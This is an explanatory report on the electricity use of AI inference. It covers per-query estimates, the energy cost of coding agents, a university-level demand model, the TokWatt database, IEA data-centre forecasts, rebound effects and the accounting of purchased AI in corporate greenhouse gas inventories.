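Measurements give the best support for a figure in the tenths of a watt-hour. The ML.ENERGY benchmark and Caravaca and colleagues both tested Llama 3.1 405B, which is probably larger than GPT-4o, with requests processed in batches. After conversion to 8-bit precision where necessary, both results are about 0.21 Wh of GPU energy for a short answer. Together with Google's metered figure, these results make it likely that a short GPT-4o answer in 2025 used a few tenths of a watt-hour and unlikely that it used 3 Wh, but they don't determine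 whether it used 0.2 or 0.6 Wh.

These estimates may not apply to ChatGPT at the end of 2026, because OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and later models. Oviedo and colleagues project that better hardware alone could lower the energy of a standard query to 0.16 Wh, better serving software alone to 0.11 Wh, and better models alone to 0.08 Wh. Longer reasoning increases the energy per query. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, concludes that energy per query is becoming a poor unit of measurement, because a single request may now set off many calls to the model.

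### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

OpenAI appears to have published nothing more detailed than Altman's sentence. According to Willison, reporters asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini team for energy figures in 2025, and all three refused to share useful numbers. Google published its measurement later that year. Johnson wrote in early 2026 that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published a sustainability report or detailed emissions data.

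Anthropic seems never to have published a figure per query, so estimates for its Claude models can't be checked against one. Mytton's 2026 commentary lists OpenAI, Mistral and Google, but not Anthropic, as companies that had published numbers over the previous year. *How Hungry is AI?* estimates that a 300-token answer from Claude 3.7 Sonnet uses 0.84 Wh, twice as much as one from GPT-4o. But it assumes the same server and batch size for both models, so the difference may only reflect Claude taking twice as long to answer.

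## Coding agents and a university's AI use: when the typical prompt misleads

Most estimates for ChatGPT and Gemini describe one question and one answer. But after a single instruction, a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code searches files, runs commands and edits code until it ends the task, and each step needs another call to the model. *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (2025) describes agents that often make dozens of calls for one request. There are no energy figures from Anthropic, so the best-known estimates come from users who counted the tokens in their own logs.

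### Rereading the conversation

The model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's software resends the whole conversation each time. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, gives the example of asking Claude Code to familiarise itself with a project. The model replies with requests to list a folder and search for files. His laptop carries them out and sends back the results, along with everything that came before, and the model responds with more requests. One short message turns into five or ten large queries. Even the first is large, because Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up almost 20,000 tokens before he types anything.

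If the first call reads S tokens and each later call adds d more, then K calls read

K × S + d × K × (K − 1) ÷ 2

If an agent's context starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with each call, the model processes 245,000 input tokens over ten calls and almost 7 million over 100. Ten times as many calls therefore use about 28 times as many input tokens.

Energy grows more slowly than this because providers keep the key-value cache between calls, so the model doesn't have to process the old text again. The chip still has to fetch the cache for every token the model writes. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) measured loops of up to six steps, with and without the earlier conversation, and teams of up to 30 agents that read each other's messages. Energy should grow with the number of steps or agents raised to a power between 1 and 2. For teams running a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a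 batch size of 16, the exponent was about 1.25, so doubling the team multiplied the energy by about 2.4.

### Two users' logs

Couch, a software developer, analysed 8,825 requests from his own use of Claude Code. The logs give exact token counts but no energy, so he needed a factor for each kind of token. He started from Epoch AI's estimate of 40 Wh for a GPT-4o query with a 100,000-token prompt and an answer of about 530 tokens. Anthropic charges five times as much for an output token as for an input token, and he assumed that the energy has the same ratio:

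40 Wh ÷ (100,000 + 5 × 530) = 0.00039 Wh per input token

The other ratios also came from Anthropic's prices. A cache write is new text that the model processes and stores, and a cache read is stored text that it reuses.

| Kind of token | Price relative to fresh input | Energy per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 1 | 390 Wh |
| Cache write | 1.25 | 490 Wh |
| Cache read | 0.1 | 39 Wh |
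| Output | 5 | 1,950 Wh |

His median session had 24 requests. He typed five of them, and the other 19 returned tool results. The session processed 592,439 tokens and used an estimated 41 Wh, nearly 140 times as much as a typical 0.3 Wh query. He often runs two or three agents at once, and his median day came to 1,300 Wh.

Couch calls this "napkin math" and concedes that prices reflect business strategy as well as energy. He also chose the long-context case to get a pessimistic result. Using Epoch AI's estimate for a 10,000-token prompt instead would roughly halve all four factors, reducing the session to about 21 Wh and the day to about 660 Wh.

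Josh You, who wrote Epoch AI's estimate, suggested checking Couch's estimate against Anthropic's revenue. Couch's 1,300 Wh corresponds to about $17.50 of tokens at Anthropic's prices. If Anthropic used the same energy per dollar across all of its revenue, roughly $10 billion a year, its models would draw about 85 MW on average. Josh You estimates that they draw more than 80 MW. This suggests that Couch's estimate isn't much too high, but it could still be too low because 80 MW is only a lower limit.

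The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather did a similar analysis in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026). Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, which led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. Cache reads made up 96% of the tokens and output only 0.4%. His best estimate of the energy used is 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, the same prompts would have used less than 0.3 kWh.

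The average prompt therefore used about 150 Wh, some 600 times Google's figure. The gap is this large because each prompt set off about 12 calls, and each call used about 12 Wh, 50 times as much as a median Gemini prompt.

| | Couch | Hausfather |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in the median session | 24 | More than 100 |
| Tokens in the median session | 592,439 | About 10 million |
| Energy of the median session | 41 Wh | 600 Wh (250 to 1,200) |
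| Energy per typed prompt | About 8 Wh | 150 Wh (60 to 290) |
| Energy per day | 1,300 Wh (median) | 3,000 Wh (mean; 1,200 to 5,900) |
| Energy per million tokens | 69 Wh | 53 Wh |

The sessions differ by a factor of 15, but energy per token differs much less. Hausfather used more tokens partly because he ran large data analyses with several subagents. On his heaviest day, parallel agents working on a geospatial analysis used an estimated 11 kWh. A third user, in *AI and Energy*, estimated 100 kWh for nearly two billion tokens in a month, or about 50 Wh per million tokens.

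This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Hausfather converted his tokens with three sets of factors, from the carbon-accounting company Watershed, Couch, and a tool called claude-carbon. He describes them as independent, but Couch's and claude-carbon's both rely on Anthropic's prices. Bahi's database gives 150 Wh as its reference value for a task delegated to a coding agent, but its agent entries come from Couch and Hausfather, so it doesn't confirm their results.

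Claude Code's logs repeat a call's token total on several lines, and Hausfather found that adding up every line would have overstated his use by a factor of 2.2.

### The energy of cached context

Because nearly all his tokens were cache reads, Hausfather's range depends mainly on how much energy a cached token uses. He assumed 10% of the energy of fresh input, in line with the price, and tried 1% and 25% as limits. His three totals fit a simple formula:

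total ≈ 59 kWh + (energy of a cached token ÷ energy of a fresh one) × 1,110 kWh

The 59 kWh covers new text and output. Cache reads account for about 16% of the total at the lower limit, 65% in the central estimate and 82% at the upper limit.

Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live the Librarian!*, measured this ratio on open-weight models. They ran agents built on two Qwen 3.6 models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. They read the GPU's energy counter before and after each call, subtracted the idle power, and fitted an average energy for each kind of token. A cached token used 4 to 8% as much energy as a fresh one, depending on the model and GPU. If the same were true of Claude, Hausfather's total would be about 110 to 150 kWh, and his upper limit of 25% would look too high.

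The measurements support the price ratio for cached text but not the one for output. An output token used 32 to 103 times as much energy as a fresh input token, compared with Couch's assumption of five. The effect is clear in the average single-agent session with the 27-billion-parameter model:

| | Tokens | Energy with measured factors | Energy with Couch's factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 100,000 | 0.9 Wh | 39 Wh |
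| Cached input | 2,590,000 | 1.5 Wh | 101 Wh |
| Output | 15,400 | 15.0 Wh | 30 Wh |
| Total | 2.71 million | 17.4 Wh | 170 Wh |

The GPU's counter measured 16.0 Wh for this session, so the fitted factors overestimate its energy use by about 9%. The tenfold gap between the totals is unsurprising because Couch's factors are for a much larger model and include the energy used by the rest of the data centre. The more important difference is in output's share of the energy, which is 86% with the measured factors and only 18% with Couch's.

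Total tokens can therefore be a poor guide to energy. In the same tests, a system of several cooperating agents called HyperAgent processed 41% fewer tokens than the single agent but used more than twice as much energy, because it wrote 35,400 tokens instead of 15,400. (Most of what an agent writes is reasoning and commands, so the final answer is a poor guide too.)

A commercial service probably falls between the two columns. An output token used 3.5 J in these tests, which is typical of a GPU handling one request at a time, while Chung and colleagues measured 0.15 to 0.31 J for a slightly larger Qwen model in big batches. Batching greatly reduces the energy used per output token but hardly reduces the energy used to fetch cached context, because every request has its own cache. If an output token used 0.35 J and nothing else changed, output and cached context would each account for about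 38% of the session's energy.

Shortening the context doesn't necessarily save energy. Luo and colleagues suggest that summarising it or retrieving only the relevant parts may do so. When Cho and colleagues tried a cruder method, keeping only the five latest tool results, energy use rose by 11 to 54% and the agents fixed fewer bugs. The agents had to search again for what they had lost. Giving them a search assistant that remembered earlier searches cut energy use by 11 to 30%, with about the same success rate.

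### An agent on its own server

Luo and colleagues measured the energy use of a whole server while an agent worked through 50 SWE-bench tasks, one after another. Each task used 2,989 kJ (830 Wh), 52 times the 16 Wh that Cho and colleagues measured, although both teams used 27-billion-parameter Qwen models and the same benchmark.

Part of the difference is that Luo's agent wrote about 51,000 tokens per task, more than three times as many. The rest comes from higher energy use per written token. The 830 Wh includes the energy used by the host processors and fans, and by the GPUs while they waited for the agent's commands to run. The waiting GPUs still drew about 150 watts in total. Luo's team also stored the model's parameters at 16 bits, compared with 8 in Cho's tests, and used GPUs with slower memory.

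Per written token, the agent used 63 times as much energy as the same server did when answering 16 chat requests a second. Most of this gap isn't specific to agents, since mathematics problems run one at a time used 32 times as much as the batched chat. The agent's growing context and the waiting for tools probably account for only about a factor of two. A commercial provider can batch calls from many users and serve someone else while one user's commands run. The 830 Wh is therefore realistic for an agent alone on this kind of server, but probably far too high for the same model in a busy service.

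Higher energy use doesn't guarantee better work either. *Promoting Sustainable Web Agents* (2025) measured the energy use of open-source agents that carry out tasks on websites and found that those using more energy did not complete more steps correctly.

### A model of a university

A university's AI use ranges from short chats to long documents, reasoning and agents. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) models what happens when an institution estimates its electricity demand by multiplying its number of prompts by the energy used by a typical prompt.

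They first simulated single requests of six kinds, drawing the lengths of prompts and answers at random and calculating how long a server with Nvidia H200 GPUs would work on each. Since the designs of commercial models are secret, they used four stand-ins based on large open-weight models. The average request used 0.26 Wh for general chat, 1.6 Wh for reasoning and 5.5 Wh for "deep problem solving". Across all requests, the median was 0.297 Wh and the mean 0.797 Wh. The top 10% of requests used 58% of the energy, and the top 1% used 23%.

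The second part of the model adds students, staff and the agents they start. For an Australian university with 20,000 students, it estimates 17.3 MWh a year (range 3.1 to 47.1 MWh) at the level of use observed in 2026. In a 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents, the average is 287 MWh (range 42 to 831 MWh).

Multiplying the number of visible messages by the energy of the median request gives 5.1 MWh for 2026, which is too low by a factor of 3.4. For 2030, the same method is too low by a factor of 15. Garland and Heneghan attribute the shortfall to the skewed distribution of energy per request and to hidden calls, and their published totals show how much each contributes. Hidden calls add to the shortfall because they make calls outnumber messages and because many of them use more energy than an average request.

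| | 2026, observed use | 2030 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Visible messages | 17.2 million | 64.6 million |
| Visible messages × median | 5.1 MWh | 19.2 MWh |
| Using the mean instead of the median | × 2.7 | × 2.7 |
| Counting hidden calls | × 1.13 | × 2.17 |
| Allowing for heavier calls | × 1.12 | × 2.57 |
| Modelled total | 17.3 MWh | 287 MWh |

(The heavier calls also reflect differences between the university's mix of tasks and the one behind the mean of 0.797 Wh.)

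For 2026, most of the error comes from using a median, and a provider could remove that part by publishing its mean. Multiplying the number of visible messages by the mean would capture about 79% of the total. In the 2030 scenario, the same calculation would capture only 18%, so the university would also need to know how many calls its agents make and how long their contexts are.

### What is measured and what is assumed

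These totals are model estimates, not measurements of a university's electricity use. The measured part of the model is the speed of the servers. Garland and Heneghan used six published Nvidia tests to set one parameter, then compared the model with 13 others, and its predictions were within a factor of two in 12 of them. They took the servers' power draw, at 70% of the maximum, and the allowance for spare capacity and networking from Microsoft's study, so the closeness of their median to Microsoft's 0.31 Wh is not fully independent support.

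Virginia Tech reported an average of 34 chatbot messages a week per active user, and Cedarville University reported about 49. The model's most likely value for weekly messages per active user is 30 in 2026 and 80 in 2030.

The model assumes that general chat makes up 20 to 40% of messages, reasoning 12 to 25% and deep problem solving 2 to 10%. With its average energy for each task, the lightest mix within the assumed ranges would use 0.61 Wh per message and the heaviest 1.28 Wh. The finding that the top 10% of requests use almost 60% of the energy also depends on an illustrative mix. Some skew is very likely, since Google reported one in its own traffic, but its size at a university is unknown.

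The number of agent calls is also an assumption, and the 2030 result depends heavily on it. Agents account for about 8% of the electricity in 2026 and 78% in the 2030 scenario, where processing extra text from tools and earlier steps uses 43% of the total. The model appears to treat this text as fresh input. If a provider could cache all of it and reread it at a tenth of the energy, the 2030 total would fall from 287 MWh to roughly 180 MWh, or about 9 times the 2026 figure instead of 15. The scenario also assumes today's efficiency. Garland and Heneghan calculate that an eightfold improvement would reduce the 287 MWh to 36 MWh, still about twice the 2026 figure.

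### When AI use is too small to matter

Masley, in *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, argues that chatbots don't meaningfully raise a person's carbon footprint. For ordinary chat, the evidence supports him. The United States generates about 35 kWh of electricity per person per day, based on the annual figure that Hunner (2026) uses. A hundred chat messages at 0.3 Wh each would use 30 Wh, less than 0.1% of that. Even if the mean were 0.8 Wh, as in the university model, they would use about 0.2%.

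The argument's supporters recognise that it has a limit. The data scientist Hannah Ritchie, whom Couch quotes, excludes anyone who is "an extreme power user". Reaching 1% of the daily 35 kWh would take more than 1,100 chat messages, but only eight or nine of Couch's median sessions, or two or three of Hausfather's average prompts. Hunner puts Couch's 1,300 Wh day at 3.7% of the 35 kWh. Microsoft's *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* projects that agentic queries will use more than ten times as much energy as ordinary ones. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the factor for the most demanding uses in the hundreds or thousands.

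Even heavy use accounts for a modest share of a person's total emissions. Hausfather estimates that his Claude Code use would consume 1.1 MWh a year, about a tenth of an average US household's electricity. On the average US grid, that would emit about 370 kg of CO₂ equivalent, or 2% of the average American's annual footprint. He compares these emissions to those from half a return flight between San Francisco and New York.

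A few such users can use more electricity than thousands of people who only chat. Sixteen people with Hausfather's habits would use about as much as the 2026 model's estimate for the entire 20,000-student university. A university that counts prompts would hardly notice them, because each would type only about 20 a day.

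## From one task to total demand: TokWatt and the International Energy Agency

The university model multiplied the energy of each kind of task by the number of times people ran it. Doing the same for the whole world requires energy figures for many tasks. TokWatt, the database that Bahi released in October 2026, collects 134 published estimates from 13 sources, covering 20 tasks from classifying a text to a developer's day with coding agents. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, instead starts with the total, estimating how much electricity all the world's data centres use.

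### TokWatt's flags and conversion rule

TokWatt has a flag for each of the five components described earlier (accelerators, host, idle capacity, facility overhead and embodied impact). The flag shows whether an estimate counts that component fully, approximately, partly or not at all, or whether this is unstated in the source. Of the 132 estimates with an energy value, 127 count the accelerators, 112 the host and 94 the facility overhead, but only one fully counts idle capacity.

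Bahi converts the estimates to a common boundary of accelerators, host and overhead by multiplying each by a factor that depends on its flags:

| What the estimate counts | Factor | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators but not the host | 1.72 | 3 |
| Host but not overhead | 1.13 | 19 |
| Both, or more, or no stated boundary | 1 | 110 |

The factor of 1.72 is Google's ratio of total to accelerator energy, and 1.13 is the median PUE in Bahi's sources. The first factor is slightly too high here, because Google's total includes idle machines and the common boundary does not. Without idle machines, the ratio is about 1.6, based on Google's rounded figures. The difference hardly affects the results, because few estimates need the factor. When Bahi tried other factors, or none, the values for the seven tasks tested changed by at most 12%.

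Google's study provides a check on the rule because it gives both a narrow and a full figure for a Gemini prompt. Multiplying the narrow figure of 0.10 Wh by 1.72 gives 0.17 Wh, which is less than the full figure of 0.24 Wh. Bahi attributes the gap to the narrow figure coming from busy machines in Google's most efficient data centres, and says the rule cannot correct for utilisation. Google's full measurement for those data centres is also about 0.17 Wh, which supports this explanation. The rule therefore accounted correctly for the equipment that the narrow figure leaves out, and the remaining 0.07 Wh is the difference between Google's most efficient data centres and its average one.

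### From a factor of 100 to a factor of 1.8

After conversion, the 33 estimates for a short chat answer range from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, a factor of 100. The lowest is for an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the highest is de Vries-Gao's 2023 estimate for ChatGPT. Bahi then selects the five estimates for the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a typical large commercial service. These come from Google, Epoch AI, Microsoft, Altman, and Jegham and colleagues, and range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh, a factor of 1.8.

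This is good evidence that most of the hundredfold spread comes from comparing different systems. It is weaker evidence that the true figure lies within the narrow range, because only one of the five estimates is a measurement and the modelled ones share assumptions about hardware. The narrow range also depends on which estimates count as comparable. Bahi's reference set for short answers has two more estimates, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and including them widens the spread to a factor of 4.

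The reference value for each task is the median of such a set. For short answers it is 0.34 Wh, which is Altman's figure, the only one of the seven without a published method. The neighbouring estimates are close enough that dropping it would change little. For other tasks the evidence is thinner:

| Task | Reference value | Range | Estimates used | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh | 7 | 5 |
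| One image | 1.2 Wh | 0.63–13 Wh | 3 | 2 |
| Chat over a long document | 2.9 Wh | 2.5–6.0 Wh | 3 | 2 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh | 10 | 2 |
| One short video | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 Wh | 3 | 2 |
| One task given to an agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh | 1 | 1 |

*How Hungry is AI?* supplies 91 of the 134 rows, including nine of the ten used for the reasoning-answer value, so that value depends on the study's guess that eight requests share a server. Of the 19 reference values, 12 rest on a single source. Bahi, the only author, chose the sources, wrote the selection rules and checked every row alone. Each row names the table or section its number came from, so readers can check it quickly. TokWatt is most useful as an annotated index. Its medians summarise the literature but add no new evidence, and Bahi advises against using them to rank commercial products or to comply with regulations.

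### From watt-hours to gigawatts

If N people each use E watt-hours a day, their average power draw is

power = N × E ÷ 24 hours

A billion people using E watt-hours each consume E gigawatt-hours a day, so for them the formula becomes

power in gigawatts = E ÷ 24

Every 24 Wh per person per day thus adds one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Bahi applies this to several patterns of use:

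| Daily use per person | Energy per person | Average power for a billion people | Energy per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 short answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.014 GW | 0.12 TWh |
| 20 short answers, 3 reasoning answers | 21 Wh | 0.88 GW | 7.7 TWh |
| The same, plus 1 long document, 2 images and 1 agent task | 176 Wh | 7.3 GW | 64 TWh |
| 20 short answers, 10 agent tasks | 1,510 Wh | 63 GW | 550 TWh |

A billion chat answers a day therefore draw about 14 MW, a small load even for a single data centre. In the last row, agent tasks account for all but 0.3 GW of the 63 GW total. This total is close to the 64.5 GW that all data centres will draw on average in 2026, according to a forecast from the research firm Gartner, cited by Bahi.

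The formula only converts units, so any error must come from its inputs. The 150 Wh per agent task comes from Hausfather's logs of his own work. Over the range he gives, the last row would be from 25 to 122 GW. Ten tasks a day is half of what Hausfather typed, but he is a heavy user, and a billion people is about an eighth of humanity. The calculation also holds energy per task fixed. If an agent task took a tenth as much energy by the time a billion people used agents this much, the draw would be 6.5 GW. Bahi offers these patterns as illustrations of scale, not forecasts.

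### How the IEA counts

The IEA's estimate doesn't use the number of prompts at all. Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, explain that it starts from the number of servers shipped each year, which market research firms track. Assumptions about how long servers last turn shipments into an installed stock. The average power of a server is then

average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

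A server that draws 3 kW when idle and 10 kW at most would average 7.2 kW at 60% utilisation (invented figures). The IEA adds storage and network equipment, then multiplies by a PUE for each region and type of data centre. For 2025, this gives 352 TWh for the computing equipment and, with an average PUE of 1.38, 485 TWh in total. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.)

The IEA calls this approach bottom-up because it adds up pieces of equipment, but it is top-down compared with TokWatt because it produces a total without any information about what the servers were doing.

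The advantage of counting hardware is that servers can't use electricity until they are built. Spencer and Singh cite analysts who expect the supply of high-end memory to limit new AI servers to about 25 GW a year through 2027. Lists of planned projects aren't limited by supply. In Texas, requests from large users to connect to the grid, mostly for data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, compared with the state's record peak demand of 85 GW. Many of these projects will never be built. The IEA's method is weaker on how servers are used after delivery, because it applies US estimates of utilisation rates and server lifetimes to the whole world.

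Its projections depend on four sets of assumptions:

| Data-centre electricity use | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Base Case | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh |
| Lift-Off (faster adoption, fewer bottlenecks) | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh |
| High Efficiency (same demand for services as the Base Case) | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
| Headwinds (slower adoption, less investment) | 833 TWh | 942 TWh |

In the Base Case, data centres' share of the world's electricity demand rises from slightly more than 1.5% in 2025 to about 3% in 2030. According to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026), the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, puts their 2030 demand at about 1,000 TWh and the rise in their emissions at 70%. Gartner expects demand of more than 1,200 TWh, so forecasts for four years ahead differ by hundreds of terawatt-hours.

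A world average can also hide large local loads. According to Spencer and Singh, data centres use as much as 20 to 30% of the electricity in some of the states and metropolitan areas where they cluster. Average power also understates the capacity that has to be installed. The 485 TWh corresponds to an average of 55 GW, but installed capacity was 114 GW. At the same ratio, Bahi's 63 GW for agents and chat would need about 130 GW of data centre capacity.

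### AI's share and inference's share

Spencer and Singh project that AI-focused data centres, those with large numbers of accelerators, will use about 465 TWh in 2030, or about half the total for all data centres. This is more than three times their use in 2025, which must therefore have been less than 155 TWh, or under a third of that year's total. Gartner forecasts that servers optimised for AI will account for 31% of data-centre consumption in 2026. The two shares are similar, though Spencer and Singh's covers whole buildings and Gartner's covers servers. Both only roughly measure AI's electricity use, because conventional data centres also run some AI models and accelerators also do other kinds of computing.

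Much less is known about how AI's electricity use is split between training and inference. Spencer and Singh write that the balance "has already shifted decisively from training to inference", but they give no percentage.

They also calculate that ten billion text queries a day, four times ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, would use about 3.6 TWh a year at 1 Wh each. The 1 Wh figure is deliberately high to allow for some reasoning and images, but the total is still less than 1% of what data centres use.

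These two statements are hard to reconcile. If AI-focused data centres used 150 TWh in 2025 and half of it went to inference, then inference used 75 TWh, about 20 times the energy of the ten billion queries. Agents could account for this, since 1.4 billion agent tasks a day at 150 Wh each would use about 75 TWh a year. A mixture of video, search, recommendation systems, business software and idle machines could also account for it. The IEA acknowledges that no comprehensive statistics exist on how often and how intensively people use AI, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

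The two approaches also count different things. TokWatt's common boundary excludes training and idle capacity, while the IEA's total includes both, along with storage, networks and non-AI computing. Their dates don't match either. TokWatt's reference values describe systems from 2023 to 2026, and the IEA reports that the energy needed for an AI task has recently been falling at least tenfold a year. Combining one year's task figure with the next year's traffic could therefore make the total wrong by a factor of ten.

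To close the gap, providers would have to publish how many tasks of each kind they serve, the average energy each kind uses, and the electricity they use for training. Spencer and Singh note that none of the companies with published per-query figures has said how it will divide its planned capacity between such uses.

### Does efficiency increase total use?

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, and AI-focused data centres 50% more, even as energy per task fell. Total data-centre electricity use had grown by an average of 12% a year over the five years to 2024, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*.

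If energy per task had fallen tenfold everywhere while AI-focused data centres used 1.5 times as much electricity, they would have run 15 times as many tasks. Major providers reported three times as many users and five times as much revenue. Each user may well have sent more requests, and some of the extra electricity went to training. But the tenfold fall probably describes the same task from one year to the next, whereas the average task has become more demanding as people have started using reasoning models and agents.

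Many writers explain the growth by the rebound effect, in which efficiency makes a service cheaper and people respond by using more of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when better steam engines increased the demand for coal. Economists express rebound as a percentage, as in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025):

rebound = (1 − actual saving ÷ expected saving) × 100%

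If an improvement should cut consumption from 100 to 50 TWh but consumption falls only to 80, the rebound is 60%. If consumption rises to 120 TWh because of the improvement, the rebound is 140%. Economists call a rebound above 100% backfire. The same paper cites a simulation in which every sector of an economy became 5% more efficient. The rebound was 30% in the short run and 50% in the long run, so at least half of the expected saving remained.

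Claims about AI are often stronger than this. *Expert Assessment* (2025) calls rebound one of the best-supported mechanisms by which AI harms the environment. Its industrial example is Meta, which found that its electricity demand for AI kept growing despite large efficiency gains, because those gains encouraged new uses. Meta is well placed to explain its own trend, but its explanation doesn't show how demand would have grown without the gains.

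Other figures have the same limitation. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that the workload of data centres grew by 340% while their energy use grew by 20 to 70%, so energy per unit of work fell by 61 to 73%. These totals would be the same whether the workload would have grown that much anyway, in which case efficiency prevented most of the increase in energy use, or cheaper computing caused most of the growth, in which case the rebound was large.

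Which case applies depends on how strongly demand responds to price. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) names elastic demand for computing as a condition of direct rebound, alongside the efficiency gain itself. Elasticity is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the price of a task falls in step with its energy, and elasticity stays constant, an efficiency gain by a factor of g multiplies total energy use by

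g^(elasticity − 1)

When efficiency improves, total energy use rises if elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013 and one of about 0.5 from a more recent study of cloud computing. After a tenfold efficiency gain, energy use would rise by 58% under the first estimate and fall by 68% under the second. Both estimates are for rented cloud machines in general, and the paper reports finding none for matrix multiplication, the calculation that takes up most of an AI model's work.

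The price of an AI task also doesn't have to follow its energy use. Spencer and Singh put the cost of building an advanced AI data centre, including computers, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. At an assumed 10 cents per kWh, the electricity to run one kilowatt continuously for five years costs about $4,400. Better cooling saves only electricity, so it hardly changes the price of an answer and should cause little rebound. Software that gets ten times as many answers from the same chip also spreads the chip's cost over more answers. A large rebound is most plausible from this kind of improvement, and software and models have produced much of the recent fall in energy per task.

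Showing that efficiency causes growth would require a price change unrelated to demand or model quality. A provider could offer a random group of customers a lower price for the same model and compare their token and energy use with that of a group paying the old price. The memory shortage might serve as a natural experiment. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and if this raised some providers' prices more than others', their customers' reactions would provide some evidence about elasticity. Without such a comparison, the effect of lower prices is hard to separate from the effect of better answers, because new models tend to be both cheaper and better.

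A short experiment could still underestimate the effect because it would miss uses that nobody attempts until they become cheap, such as agents that run all day. It would also provide little evidence about people who use chatbots for free, since they respond to usage limits rather than prices.

The IEA's High Efficiency Case assumes zero rebound, with the same demand for AI and other digital services as in the Base Case. On that assumption, efficiency saves 77 TWh in 2030. A rebound of 50% would reduce the saving to about 38 TWh, and a rebound above 100% (backfire) would push consumption above the Base Case.

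## Company emissions reports: accounting for purchased AI

A company that buys AI services can often find out how much it uses them, although nobody can determine total use worldwide. Many companies publish an annual inventory of their greenhouse gas emissions, which should include emissions from purchased AI.

Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), emissions from the electricity used to generate an AI answer count as Scope 2 for whoever runs the data centre. For the customer, they count as Scope 3, in Category 1, "purchased goods and services". By design, both inventories include the same emissions. Category 1 covers all emissions up to the point where the customer receives the service (a "cradle-to-gate" boundary), so it also includes a share of the emissions from making the servers and constructing the building. If a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the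 emissions from the electricity count as its own Scope 2.

Every customer has an invoice. Those who call a model through a programming interface (API) also get token counts, and those who use a cloud platform can see the cloud region as well. A company that pays per seat for a chat assistant may get only a message count. When AI is bundled with other software, the company knows only the subscription price.

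### Two frameworks

Two frameworks from 2026 convert these data into emissions estimates. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) set out a four-tier method in June, which Llopis-Garcia has since revised. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline et al., 2026) proposed a three-tier method in August.

| What the company has | Llopis-Garcia | Bistline and colleagues | Stated uncertainty |
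|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own emissions figure | Tier 3: use it as reported | Provider Tier: tokens × supplier's emissions per token | Depends on the supplier |
| Token counts | Tier 2a: weighted tokens × factor for model class and region | Activity Tier: tokens × default energy × PUE × grid intensity | −18% to +29% from the inputs alone (Llopis-Garcia, mid-size models) |
| Messages or seats | Tier 2b: convert to tokens, then as in Tier 2a | Start with the Spend Tier | −50% to +130% on the token count (Llopis-Garcia) |
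| Invoice only | Tier 1: 0.118 kg per euro, at 2019 prices | Spend Tier: 0.134 kg per dollar | Wrong by several times in either direction (Bistline and colleagues) |

Llopis-Garcia considers Tier 3 empty at present, because no major provider offers customers independently checked emissions figures for a particular AI model or service.

For token counts, Llopis-Garcia first weights the tokens by the energy they need:

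effective tokens = (output + 0.30 × new input + 0.05 × cached input) ÷ 1.339

The energy data come from the ML.ENERGY benchmark, whose figures per output token already include the energy used to read the prompt. Dividing by 1.339 avoids counting that part twice. Three factors then scale up the GPU energy, for the rest of the server (1.50), idle machines (1.10) and the building's overhead (1.20). The emissions are

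effective tokens × (energy × grid intensity + hardware + building) + all tokens × training

Bistline and colleagues use fixed values per 1,000 tokens. For a large cloud operator, these are

electricity = (input tokens × 0.32 Wh + output tokens × 0.96 Wh) ÷ 1,000 × PUE

emissions = electricity × grid intensity + 0.017 kg per million tokens for hardware

They add training as a separate line, at 0.1 kg per million tokens. For an unknown provider, their energy values are more than twice as high.

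### From tokens to kilograms

Llopis-Garcia's example is an invented 200-person firm that buys 120 million tokens of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API for about $525. Of these, 90 million are input and 30 million output, and none are cached:

(30 + 0.30 × 90) ÷ 1.339 = 42.6 million effective tokens

OpenAI discloses neither the model's size nor the region. Llopis-Garcia therefore places GPT-4o in a middle class of models, based on its price, and uses the world-average grid, at 483 g/kWh. A million effective tokens then cause 0.1187 kg of CO₂ equivalent, of which 0.1139 kg comes from electricity, and training adds 0.00293 kg per million tokens of any kind:

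42.6 × 0.1187 + 120 × 0.00293 = 5.4 kg

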